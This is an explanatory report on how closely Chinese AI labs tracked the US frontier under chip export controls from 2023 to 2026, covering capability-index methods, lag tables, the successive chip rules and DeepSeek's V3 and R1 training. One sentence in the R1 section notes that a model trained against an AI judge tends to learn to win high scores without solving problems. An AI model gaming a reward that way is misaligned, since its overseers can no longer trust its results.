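# How closely Chinese AI labs tracked the US frontier under export controls, 2023 to 2026

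## What the lag is and how it is measured

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell leading AI chips to China, but Chinese developers have continued to release strong language models. DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) have each had the best Chinese model at some point since 2024, and those models have usually matched US models released about six months earlier. Some restricted chips still reached China for most of this period, so the record shows how far behind a rival state's AI industry stays when the best chips are hard to get, rather than what a complete cut-off would do.

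The lag matters to anyone who wants fewer, better-supervised projects building the most powerful AI systems, because a merger of US projects, or a legal limit on them, binds only the countries that accept it. If Chinese developers were two years behind, a supervised US project would have that long to work carefully before they reached the same point, but a three-month lag would leave it very little time. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, recently asked whether Chinese labs would also slow down if the United States slowed its AI development, or carry on at roughly the same speed.

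### The basic terms

The *frontier* is the set of the most capable AI models that exist at a given date. People usually count only released models, which leaves out those that companies have finished but not yet released.

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, counted in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. More compute generally produces a better model, and Chinese developers have much less of it than US developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter issue from a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

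An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading US companies keep their weights private and sell access to their models.

*Export controls* are US rules that require a licence to send certain chips, equipment or related services to listed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. To decide whether a chip or a data centre falls under the rules, BIS compares its *total processing performance* (TPP), a rating of computing power, with a fixed threshold.

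*Consolidation* means bringing frontier AI development into one or a few supervised projects, so that fewer dangerous systems get built. A *critical attempt* is building or deploying a system so capable that nobody could undo a failure to control it. Every developer that reaches that level makes at least one critical attempt of its own. The lag determines how long a consolidated project would be the only one able to make such attempts.

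### Looking backward and looking forward

China's lag behind the United States can mean two things. Suppose a US model scores 140 in January and another scores 150 in July, when a Chinese model first reaches 140. The *backward-looking gap* is six months, the time since a US model reached China's current score. The *forward-looking gap* is the time China will need to reach 150, which nobody knows in July. The two gaps will be equal if Chinese developers also gain ten points in six months, but the forward-looking gap will be longer if they need nine.

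The two measures can give very different results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), calculates both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. The backward-looking measure puts Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier. The forward-looking measure uses Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic launched in April 2026. If the Chinese trend continues, Chinese models will match Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a 90% band from about 9 to 14 months. That forecast relies on a preliminary score for Kimi K3, an estimated score for Mythos Preview, and the assumption that the Chinese trend stays linear.

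*Lag* normally means the backward-looking gap, and nearly all published figures measure that gap because the forward-looking one is always a forecast. But anyone planning a consolidation needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is the time between the leading project reaching some dangerous level and the next developer reaching it. A backward-looking gap of seven months implies a forward-looking gap of seven months only if the follower keeps the leader's pace. If the leader slows down, the follower's pace could change too, because followers learn from leaders.

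### How many tests become one score

Finding when a US model was as capable as Chinese models are now requires a scale that covers both. Single benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on their models, work poorly for this. A test that separated good models from bad ones in 2023 may give every model nearly full marks by 2025, and developers have often run different tests on the two models being compared.

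The research institute Epoch AI compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index relies on *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. If one model took tests A and B and another took tests B and C, their scores on B show which model is stronger, and the pattern of scores shows which tests are hard. With enough overlaps, every model and every test can be placed on a single scale. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

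Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, which is its ECI. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score, between 0 and 1, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the expected score rises as capability increases. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. On WeirdML, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% and one with 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own level sharply but is of little use for models far above or below it. WeirdML separates models less sharply but is useful over a wider range of capability.

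A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the observed scores. The fit uses only these scores, not release dates, countries or compute. Since the raw scale is arbitrary, Epoch rescales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150. Every other model gets a score relative to those two, with a range of uncertainty. A model needs at least four usable benchmark results to get a score.

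An ECI of 145 has meaning only in comparison with other scores. When the index came out, Epoch AI noted that a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote, but Epoch runs the index independently.

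### From scores to months

In its analysis of the United States and China, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on each day and measures how long ago the leading US model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Epoch reports that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier in that time came from the United States. It counts Google DeepMind's models as American, although the company is partly British. The analysis is undated, but the newest model in its data came out on 17 December 2025.

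The table below applies the same idea to the days on which a new Chinese record appeared, leaving out records that beat the previous one by less than a point. The lag is the time from the release of the latest US record-holder that the Chinese model equalled or beat, with Epoch's one-point tolerance, to the Chinese model's own release. The last column instead starts from the release of the first US record-holder that was more than a point better than the Chinese model. Progress between releases can't be observed, so the true lag lies between the two figures. The first six rows use the scores in Epoch's US–China data, and the other six use a later edition of the index, which Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026.

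| Chinese record | Released | US model it matched | Released | Lag (months) | Months since a US model was clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 13.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
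| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 28 May 2025 | o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 Mar 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
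| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

On this measure, Chinese developers did not steadily narrow the gap. The figures in both columns rose over 2025 and fell somewhat in 2026, and Kimi K3 in July 2026 was no nearer to the frontier than DeepSeek-R1 had been 18 months earlier. The record-holders in the September 2026 data are all still American.

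The early rows for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 are less reliable than the rest because the US–China data give different versions of a model the same score. The December 2024 and March 2025 versions of DeepSeek-V3 share one score, and so do two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model behind the last figure in the Qwen2.5 row. When the later edition scores the versions separately, the December version of V3 drops from 136.5 to 133.1, its US match becomes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its lag rises from 3.4 to 6.2 months.

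Ten of the twelve lags in the table are shorter than Epoch's seven-month average because Epoch averages over all days, while the table shows only the days of Chinese releases, when the lag is shortest. After each release, the lag grows by one day every day until the next one. Qwen3-235B Thinking, for example, was four months behind when it came out in July 2025. In the same data, no Chinese model beat it by more than a few hundredths of a point before the year ended, so by mid-December the United States had been at that level for nearly nine months.

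### How much a month of lag can bear

The 14-month maximum partly reflects Chinese weakness in 2023 and early 2024, but it also owes a good deal to the uneven pace of US progress. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, while the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A model that matched GPT-4 at the end of that year would count as a year behind, even though it was nearly as capable as the best US model. The maximum is also sensitive to small differences in score. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in February 2024, scored 1.03 points above DeepSeek-V2. If the difference had been 0.03 points smaller, DeepSeek-V2 would have counted as matching Claude 3 Opus, and the table would show a lag of about two months instead of 14.

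Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, which can also change the measured lag. In the September 2026 edition, GPT-4 scores 1.6 points above DeepSeek-V2, so V2 no longer matches it, but Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released a month after V2, does.

The faster the frontier rises, the fewer months of lag each point represents. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A one-point error in a score therefore used to change the measured lag by two months, and now changes it by slightly less than one.

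Because the frontier has risen more steadily since 2024, the lag can also be measured by fitting a line through the record-holders and finding when it passed the follower's score, which is the method scaling01 prefers. This smooths out the effect of when models happened to be released, but it also hides any real break in the trend. Epoch's fitted line for the frontier passed Kimi K3's score of 157.3 around 10 February 2026, which makes the lag about five months and agrees well with the table. But Kimi K3's score has a 90% range from 154.7 to 159.7, and the ends of that range give lags of about seven and three months, respectively. A difference of one month between two Chinese models, or between two published estimates, is well within that uncertainty.

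The same gap can also look different in points and in months. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months and by 8 points on average. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months. The measures probably disagree because the closed models had just improved sharply, which widened the gap in points even though they had been at the open-weight models' level only recently. Chinese models make up most of the open-weight frontier, so much the same ambiguity applies to the gap between the countries.

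### Tests that developers can train for

A developer can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, so that its scores overstate what it can do elsewhere. In its notes on the index, Epoch AI writes that there is some evidence that developers tune open-weight models this way more aggressively, in which case the measured lag is too short. Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which addresses the problem of developers publishing only their best scores but not the problem of models tuned to the benchmarks.

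SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores and found the developers' own figures 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between US and Chinese labs. The exaggeration therefore mostly cancels out when the two countries' labs are compared. But because both scores in a pair come from the same test, this check cannot detect a model that has learned the test and little beyond it.

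The choice of tests matters more. The same SPAR project found that the measured gap between the two countries varied almost fivefold with the metric. For example, scaling01 put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier on the ECI, but 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where agent tasks and short coding problems carry 58% of the weight. Kimi K3's coding was comparable to that of the current US leaders, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. A single lag figure therefore averages subjects in which China is nearly level with subjects in which it is well behind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, uses yet another scale.

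### Models that nobody outside has seen

Epoch dates a model by its public release, but the company may have had it for months by then. If US companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do, release dates make the lag look shorter than it is.

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its own documentation shows that employees had access from 24 February, six weeks earlier. scaling01, who reports this, adds that the February model may have been a slightly different version, and guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could generally add a month to the gap. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, whereas Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out, and adds two months to the US lead for this reason. That would raise Epoch's average lag from seven months to about nine.

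The two months are a personal estimate, and one case of six weeks is weak evidence for it. The direction seems right, however, and all the hidden months matter for consolidation, because a system too capable to control is dangerous from the day it runs inside a laboratory. The relevant date is therefore when each developer first has such a system, which no public index records.

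## October 2022 to mid-2024: the first chip controls and the race to match GPT-4

BIS released its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The officials who wrote it were concerned with supercomputers, weapons design and surveillance at least as much as with language models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model in Epoch's data matched it until May 2024, the longest lag in that record.

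### The two tests of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip could both exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips and score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance.

An exporter calculated the second figure by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of each operation in bits. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts different number formats on roughly the same scale. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If the result differed between formats, the highest one counted, and the exporter had to use the best speed the manufacturer advertised.

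Link speed mattered because no single chip can train a large language model. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and chips with slow links spend more time waiting. According to Fortune (2023), the White House targeted fast links because chips that have them are the best suited to networking in data centres and supercomputers.

BIS said it would refuse most licence applications. The rule also covered chips from foreign factories that used certain US technology. Without that provision, it would have achieved little, because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips. The rule applied to Chinese designs too, so a Chinese company could not design a chip that met both conditions and order it from abroad.

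The rule also covered chip factories inside China. In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security’s (BIS) rule* (2022), Thea Kendler, the head of export administration at BIS, said exporters needed a licence to supply US tools to Chinese factories that made advanced logic chips (16 or 14 nanometres and below), working memory of 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. US citizens, residents and companies also needed a licence to support such factories. BIS wanted to keep China from making its own substitutes for the chips it could no longer buy.

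### What officials hoped for

Kendler said that the United States had tried to keep a "relative" advantage over its competitors but would now seek "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. BIS gave mainly military reasons for the controls. It argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and improve the design of nuclear weapons and missiles, and using AI to monitor its own citizens.

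This was an aim rather than a forecast, and it included no number of years to compare with the record. The early numerical estimates were about money. According to Fortune, Nvidia disclosed in August 2022, after the government first restricted its best chips, that about $400 million of quarterly sales in China were at risk.

Kendler also said that BIS had drawn the rule narrowly, to cover only the most advanced chips and supercomputers of the time and to minimize harm to trade. That worked against the first aim, because it left companies free to sell chips that were nearly as good.

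### The A800 and H800

A chip escaped the rule if it failed either of the two tests, so Nvidia slowed the links on the chips it sold in China. On 7 November 2022, a month after the rule came out, the company confirmed that it was offering a new chip there called the A800, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The A800 was a version of Nvidia's A100 with links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. Nvidia later slowed the links on the A100's successor, the H100, and sold that version in China as the H800.

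A single A800 could calculate as fast as an A100. It was slower only when it had to exchange data with other chips, and good engineers can reduce that delay by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* notes that the 2022 restrictions limited supercomputers and other large installations but not the performance of the processors Chinese companies could buy.

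The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to Nvidia's modified chips in October 2023. The change took effect on 17 November, so Chinese buyers had about a year to stockpile processors after the A800 went on sale. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS told a commenter who wanted more notice before new rules began that a delay half that long, six months, in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chip-making equipment and parts for supercomputers.

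### The October 2023 revision and the H20

The revision dropped the link-speed test, so processing performance, which BIS now called total processing performance (TPP), could trigger the licence requirement by itself. The TPP threshold stayed at 4,800.

BIS also added a test of *performance density*, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones that together did the same work. The law firm Baker McKenzie names this workaround as a target of the changes. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. A lower tier of the rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

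The research firm Rhodium Group concluded in *All In* (2023) that the revision appeared to put the A800, the H800 and Intel's Gaudi2 off limits. It read the revision as a warning to chip designers not to bother developing another powerful chip for China, because the rules would be extended to cover it.

Nvidia still designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. It had about 15% of the H100's processing power, but its memory was slightly faster, and because BIS no longer restricted links between chips, Nvidia could make those as fast as the H100's. The H20 was therefore weak for training models but good for running them, where speed often depends on how quickly the chip can read its memory. Rhodium's prediction held only in part, because Washington did not restrict the H20 until 2025, and then reversed itself.

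| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Under the October 2022 rule | Under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Main threshold* | *4,800* | *600 (2022 only)* | *Licence if a chip reaches both* | *Licence at 4,800, or lower if the chip is dense* |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
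| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

The H800's processing performance was more than three times the first rule's threshold. It remained legal to export to China only because its chip-to-chip bandwidth was below the rule's separate limit.

The revision also extended the controls to more countries, because Chinese companies had begun to build data centres abroad. The new rules restricted these data centres, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023). Renting computing power from someone else's data centre remained legal. BIS also added the Chinese AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads to its list of restricted companies, which made it harder for them to have their chips made in foreign factories.

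### Memory, December 2024

Neither rule limited memory. An AI chip reads a model's weights from *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. If the memory is slow, a fast processor spends much of its time idle. Chinese companies that designed their own AI chips had to buy most of their HBM abroad.

In December 2024 BIS began to require a licence to export high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to anywhere in China. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a "memory bandwidth density" of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS justified the limit on the grounds that AI models and supercomputers need HBM's capacity and speed. The rule also covered HBM made in foreign factories, which mattered because South Korean companies make most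 of it. It did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20. The rule came seven months after a Chinese model had matched GPT-4, so it did not affect that race.

### How Chinese models reached GPT-4

Chinese companies responded to GPT-4 quickly but started from a low level. In the week that OpenAI released GPT-4, Baidu presented Ernie Bot and Z.ai released its first open ChatGLM model. Alibaba, Baichuan and 01.AI followed with open-weight models later in 2023.

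The table shows the Chinese record-holders of the period in Epoch AI's data on the United States and China, along with Qwen2-72B, which came within a fraction of a point of the record. The compute figures are Epoch's estimates, and the one for GPT-4 is the least certain.

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Share of GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
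| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 125.8 | 21 | 100% |
| Baichuan-7B | Baichuan | 1 Jun 2023 | 85.6 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan | 6 Sep 2023 | 100.2 | 0.20 | 1% |
| Qwen-14B | Alibaba | 28 Sep 2023 | 111.8 | 0.25 | 1% |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI | 2 Nov 2023 | 117.3 | 0.61 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 7 May 2024 | 125.5 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | 7 Jun 2024 | 125.3 | 3.0 | 14% |

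The highest score by a Chinese model rose 32 points in the five months from Baichuan-7B to Yi-34B. Yi-34B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo (116.6), from the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, about a year after ChatGPT came out. DeepSeek-V2 then scored within a quarter of a point of GPT-4.

The early rows probably make China look weaker than it was. Baichuan-7B was a small model with public weights, which made it easy for outsiders to test, whereas Baidu kept Ernie Bot's weights private. Epoch's data include ChatGLM2-6B, released in June 2023, but without a score. Another Chinese company may well have had a better model than Baichuan-7B in the summer of 2023.

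The date on which China matched GPT-4 is uncertain for a similar reason. Alibaba released Qwen1.5-72B in February 2024 and used more compute to train it than DeepSeek used for V2, but it has no score either. If it was already as good as GPT-4, the lag was about 11 months. In the September 2026 edition of the index, Qwen2-72B is the first Chinese model to match GPT-4, which makes the lag almost 15 months. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gives a range of 118 to 128 for DeepSeek-V2 and 119 to 130 for GPT-4. The lag also depends on which version of GPT-4 is used for comparison, since the one OpenAI released in June 2023 scored four points lower than the original.

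### Why this lag was the longest

The Chinese lag before DeepSeek-V2 was long partly because the US frontier had been advancing slowly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024. On the day before DeepSeek-V2 came out, the best Chinese score was 10 points below the best American one, a lag of 14 months. At the end of 2025 the gap was 9 points, but the lag was about nine months.

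The lag also reflected OpenAI's lead over all other labs, including American ones. Among the models with scores, Anthropic's first to match GPT-4 was Claude 3 Opus, released at the end of February 2024, almost a year after GPT-4 and only ten weeks before DeepSeek-V2. Anthropic's Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, scored 117.7, about the same as Yi-34B that month. Meta's Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, scored 113.5. Meta first matched GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, more than two months after DeepSeek did. The ranges around these scores are wide, and tuning to the benchmarks may have inflated Yi-34B's score relative to Claude 2.1's. Even so, Anthropic and Meta could buy any chip Nvidia made and still took about a year or more to match GPT-4.

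Compute explains much of the rest. None of the Chinese models of 2023 in the table used more than 3% of the compute that went into GPT-4. Meta, which no export rule restricted, trained Llama 2-70B with only 4% of GPT-4's compute, so the low Chinese figures can't simply be attributed to the export controls. Training runs on the scale of GPT-4 were still rare, and most developers in any country had not yet raised the money or built the data centres for one. DeepSeek then matched GPT-4 with about a twentieth of its compute, so a developer that came a year later could reach the same level with far less.

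The timing also counts against the controls as the main cause. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first rule, so it already led Chinese developers when the restrictions began. For most of the following 14 months, Chinese companies could legally buy A800s and H800s. The longest lag in the record therefore came when the chip rules were at their loosest, so it is weak evidence of what strict controls can achieve. Companies could also keep using the chips they had bought before November 2023, so any effect of the revision would appear only in later Chinese models.

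## December 2024 and January 2025: DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek's V2 had come level with GPT-4 in May 2024. DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, was about as good as the US models of the previous summer. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, was V3 with further training in long, step-by-step reasoning. In mathematics and competitive programming, it was roughly level with o1, which OpenAI had released in December. DeepSeek published the weights of both V3 and R1. It said training V3 had cost less than $6 million on H800s, the chips with slowed chip-to-chip links that Nvidia could sell in China until late 2023.

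DeepSeek was small but well equipped. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put its staff at about 150. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before any export restrictions, and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023.

### Training on H800s

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes four main ways to use the chips more efficiently. The largest saving came from running only a small part of the model at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Most of a language model's parameters sit in layers that process one token at a time, and V3 splits nearly all of these layers into many small networks called *experts*. A router sends each token to the experts it scores as the best matches. According to *Assembly of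 Experts* (2025), a paper on merging DeepSeek's models, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and about an eighteenth of the model is active for each token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so V3 needed roughly an eighteenth of the compute of a conventional model with the same total size and training text.

This design, a *mixture of experts*, wastes chips if the router keeps choosing the same few experts. Developers usually prevent that by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score, lowering the adjustment after each training step in which the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. The adjustment affected which experts the router chose but not how much weight their outputs received.

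*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the general idea of using only some of a model's parameters for each token back to Google's translation models of 2020, and concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough. DeepSeek did take the idea further than most. V3 used under 6% of its parameters for each token, compared with 28% (13 of 47 billion) for Mixtral, a well-known French model from late 2023.

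A second technique saves memory. While generating text, a model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token so it can refer back to them, and this store grows with the length of the conversation. V3 keeps a compressed version and rebuilds what it needs from that. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93% compared with the standard method. The technique dates from V2 and mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

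DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of 16-bit arithmetic and uses less memory. Because 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, one unusually large value can reduce the precision of all the values that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of values its own scale, using groups of 128 for the data passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of almost 2% in one test. To reduce these errors, it moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 elements. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. DeepSeek called this the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model, but Patel and colleagues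 write that leading US labs had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time.

The last problem was the links between chips. V3's experts were spread over eight servers, so tokens had to travel to the chips that held their experts, and the results had to travel back. Without a fix, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that removed nearly all of the waiting by pairing up two batches of work, so that the chips calculate for one while communicating for the other.

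DeepSeek also limited each token to at most four servers, because data moved between servers at 50 gigabytes per second but between chips in the same server at 160. Each token crossed the slower link once per server, then used the faster links inside. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's processing units only for moving data. It saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid splitting individual calculations across several chips, which requires heavy traffic between them.

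### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours, so the main run lasted around 54 days. DeepSeek estimated the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run (pre-training) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
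| Final tuning (post-training) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

These numbers are consistent with the size of the model, though many people doubted them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates the compute using the standard rule of six operations per active parameter per token. For 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 3.3 trillion trillion operations. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, puts the top speed of 2,048 H800s at 3.97 billion billion operations per second, or about 19 trillion trillion operations over 54 days. DeepSeek therefore needed to achieve only about 18% of the chips' rated 8-bit speed. Epoch AI found the reported hours "if anything high" for a model of this design. Outsiders can check the size of the model but not the number of tokens, so the estimate still relies on DeepSeek's reported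 token count.

V3 was clearly a better model than GPT-4 and used about a sixth of the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4. V2 had already matched GPT-4 with about a twentieth of its compute.

The $5.6 million covers only the final training of one model. DeepSeek said in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The compressed memory alone took a team several months to develop, according to Patel and colleagues. The figure also excludes salaries, which they say could exceed $1.3 million for promising candidates, and the cost of gathering and cleaning data. It prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour, so it excludes the cost of buying a cluster and keeping it between runs.

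Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. The V3 cluster would have been about 4% of that. These estimates measure what the company owned, including chips that High-Flyer also used, so they don't contradict the $5.6 million figure for one training run.

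The 50,000 figure is also less well supported than its frequent repetition suggests, because the public estimates seem to go back to a single firm, SemiAnalysis. The head of the data company Scale AI said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Stratechery guessed that his source was a November 2024 post by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, which said only "Hopper". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the same mistake in interviews. He corrected it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, citing SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips.

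Much of the excitement came from comparing DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that US companies were spending. Amodei objected that this compared the cost of one training run with the cost of whole companies, and wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He also argued that V3 was no cheaper than one should have expected. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by then. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse, so it would be normal for it to cost around eight times less. On those assumptions, V3 beat the trend only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost more than about $45 million.

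Amodei didn't give Sonnet's exact cost, both of his factors are rough guesses, and he runs one of DeepSeek's competitors. But Patel and colleagues also put the yearly gain from better algorithms at about fourfold and weren't surprised that somebody had matched a model from May 2024 with less compute. Amodei thought the new development was that a Chinese company had done it first.

### How R1 learned to reason

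OpenAI did not publish the method behind the o1 reasoning models it introduced in September 2024, and it hid their full reasoning from users. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, described a fairly simple way to get similar results.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, by taking V3 before its final tuning and giving it problems whose answers a computer could check. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the correct one. For programming, the code had to pass a set of tests. The model received a reward for a correct answer and could receive another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. DeepSeek didn't grade the reasoning or show the model worked solutions. It also avoided using another AI model as the judge, because in long training runs a model tends to learn how to get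 high scores from the judge without solving the problem.

This is *reinforcement learning*: the model tries things, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. DeepSeek's version, *group relative policy optimization*, has the model answer each question 16 times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer gets an *advantage*,

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

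Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It reinforces each right answer more strongly when right answers are rare, but if all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. The standard alternative needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing answers within a group avoids the need for a second model, which saves memory and compute.

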